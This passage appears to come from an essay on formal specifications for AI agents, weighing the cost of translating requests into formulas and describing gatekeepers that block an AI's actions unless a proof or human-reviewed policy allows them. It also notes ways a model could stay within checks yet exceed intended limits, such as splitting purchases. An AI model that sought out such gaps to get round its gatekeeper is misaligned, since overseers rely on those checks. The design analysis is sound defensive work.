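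A solver may not reveal a translation mistake. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which a translation changes > to <, and the solver reports that both the correct and the reversed constraints have a solution. If a traveler wants a flight under £200 but the formula requires one over £200, the solver will still find a flight.

*Position* (2026) argues for symbolic checking over checking by a model, however good, because a learned judge is only probably right, while a sound symbolic checker never accepts an invalid step. That is a good reason to leave the deduction to a symbolic checker. But the checker wouldn't catch the reversed sign, because it starts from the formula and never compares it with the English.

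*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) also starts by translating developers' intentions, but it describes its results more cautiously, as "formal program reasoning". It warns against treating them as end-to-end verification.

Still, a mistake in a formula is often easier to deal with than a mistake in an action. A person can look for it before anything happens, and software can compare several translations. *NeuroSTAR* has several generators write formulas and uses the differences in meaning between them to guide the generators toward one formula. On two strictly filtered collections, 96.4% and 100% of its formulas were correct. The researchers had removed 48.43% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, so these scores are weak evidence of how well it handles ambiguous requests.

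A formula can also be reused. If a company pays an expert £500 to check the formal version of its travel policy and then applies it to 10,000 bookings, the check costs 5 pence per booking. But nobody will reuse a formula written for one traveler's request for a flight to Oslo.

### The break-even point

Whether translation is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes the check catches. Suppose a model translates 68% of requests correctly, the system carries out every translation exactly as written, and the model takes the right action 80% of the time when it acts directly. These numbers are invented, though 68% is close to the best score on random temporal logic formulas.

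Without a check, translation produces wrong actions 32% of the time, compared with 20% for direct action. If a check catches a share c of the wrong translations, the formal step leads to fewer wrong actions when

0.32 × (1 − c) < 0.20

c > 1 − 0.20 / 0.32 = 0.375

The check therefore has to catch more than 37.5% of the wrong translations.

This calculation ignores the requests that the system refuses, including some that it had translated correctly. Suppose the check catches 75% of wrong translations but also rejects 10% of correct ones. For 1,000 requests, the results are:

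| | Acting directly | Translating and checking |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions | 800 | 612 |
| Wrong actions | 200 | 80 |
| Refused requests | 0 | 308 |

The formal step prevents 120 wrong actions but refuses 308 requests. If right actions cost nothing, a wrong action costs w and a refusal costs r, the trade is worthwhile when

120w > 308r, or w > 2.6r approximately

The formal step would be worth adding for a bank transfer, where sending money to the wrong account is far worse than a delay, but not for a restaurant recommendation, where a wrong answer is hardly worse than none. A cautious system may also have a rejection rate above 10%, since Amazon's policy checker failed to approve about 85% of correct answers.

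Instead of simply refusing a request, the system could ask the user a question or let the model act directly. If the model acted on all 308 refused requests, the total number of wrong actions would stay below 200 as long as it got at least 62% of them right. It might not, because requests that are hard to translate are probably also hard to carry out. Acting directly also skips the check, so it would be a poor choice for bank transfers.

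The comparison so far is unfair to direct action, which can have a check of its own. If a second model caught half of the wrong direct actions before they happened, only 10% would remain. The check on translations would then have to catch

1 − 0.10 / 0.32 ≈ 69%

of the wrong ones. The case for translation is thus strongest when a formula is easier to check than the action itself. Many people would find an airport and a price on a booking page easier to check than a formula.

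### Gatekeepers

Something must also use the formula. Adding meaning graphs to prompts did little to help recent language models, which had to do all the processing themselves. In guaranteed safe AI, a verifier uses the formula. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, explains in a comment on Ammann's reply that a "gatekeeper" would stand between an AI system and the world. The system could compute in any way, but it would have to supply a proof that its proposed action met the specification. The gatekeeper would block the action if the proof failed.

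Hatfield-Dodds argues that language models are far too large for verification tools to analyze. This design avoids that difficulty because the gatekeeper checks only the proposed action and its proof. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of code can check a proof, even one that was extremely hard to find.

The gatekeeper still needs a good specification. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark had proposed formal safeguards for machines that make DNA. Hatfield-Dodds took this to require proof that each sequence was safe for humans, which he said would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro answered that a safety board could draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would only have to refuse everything else. That is much more feasible, but the experts on the board would still have to decide without a proof which sequences were safe.

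Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates describe closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but talk about AI in general when they argue that guarantees are important. The complaint is fair against a proposal to formalize everything a powerful assistant might do, but it has less force against a proposal to formalize only a few limits.

### Formalizing part of a request

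Suppose the traveler writes "Find me a pleasant way to get to Oslo on the 20th, and be reasonable about early starts." The model can interpret this sentence as it likes, while separate software enforces the following rules:

```
allowed_functions = {search_direct_flight, book_flight}

book_flight is permitted only if
    total_spent + price <= 200
    and today <= "2026-10-13"
```

The rules fix the model's permissions, the amount it may spend and the deadline for booking. Everything else stays in prose. The traveler could enter the amount and the date in a form, so no model would have to translate them. This is close to the narrow interface that Dijkstra recommended.

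Hart's account of law helps explain which parts to formalize. He thought fixed rules worked well where few circumstances would change our minds, as with the rule against killing, which has few, recognizable exceptions. They also work where people need a clear line but its exact position matters less, as with which side of the road to drive on. A spending limit is similar, because the traveler benefits from having one even though £200 is no more correct than £210. Hart noted that for questions such as what counts as reasonable care, the law relies on a general standard and leaves courts to apply it to particular cases.

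Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend starting with limits that are easy to specify. Their examples include AI hardware that provably works only in a certain area or for a certain time.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) applies this approach to function calls. It checks whether a formal policy that people have reviewed allows each proposed call, given the system's trusted state and the earlier calls. Without those earlier calls, a limit of £200 per booking alone would let a model buy five tickets at £180 each. The rule above prevents this by adding up everything the model has spent.

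If every booking must pass this check, the model can't spend more than £200, book after October 13 or cancel an existing flight, even if it misreads the request completely. These limits also hold if the request is reworded or the model forgets its instructions. As with LEANGUARD, the check guarantees only that an action follows the policy as written, given the inputs it trusts. If the airline's system reports a price of £190 and adds a £40 baggage fee later, the rule will approve a trip that costs £230.

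The rules don't guarantee a pleasant trip, since the model could still choose a flight at 5 a.m. or one to the wrong city if it was cheap enough. The limit can also block a purchase the traveler would want, such as the last seat to Oslo for £210. The software can then ask the traveler to approve the extra £10, so the decision is made once the details are known.
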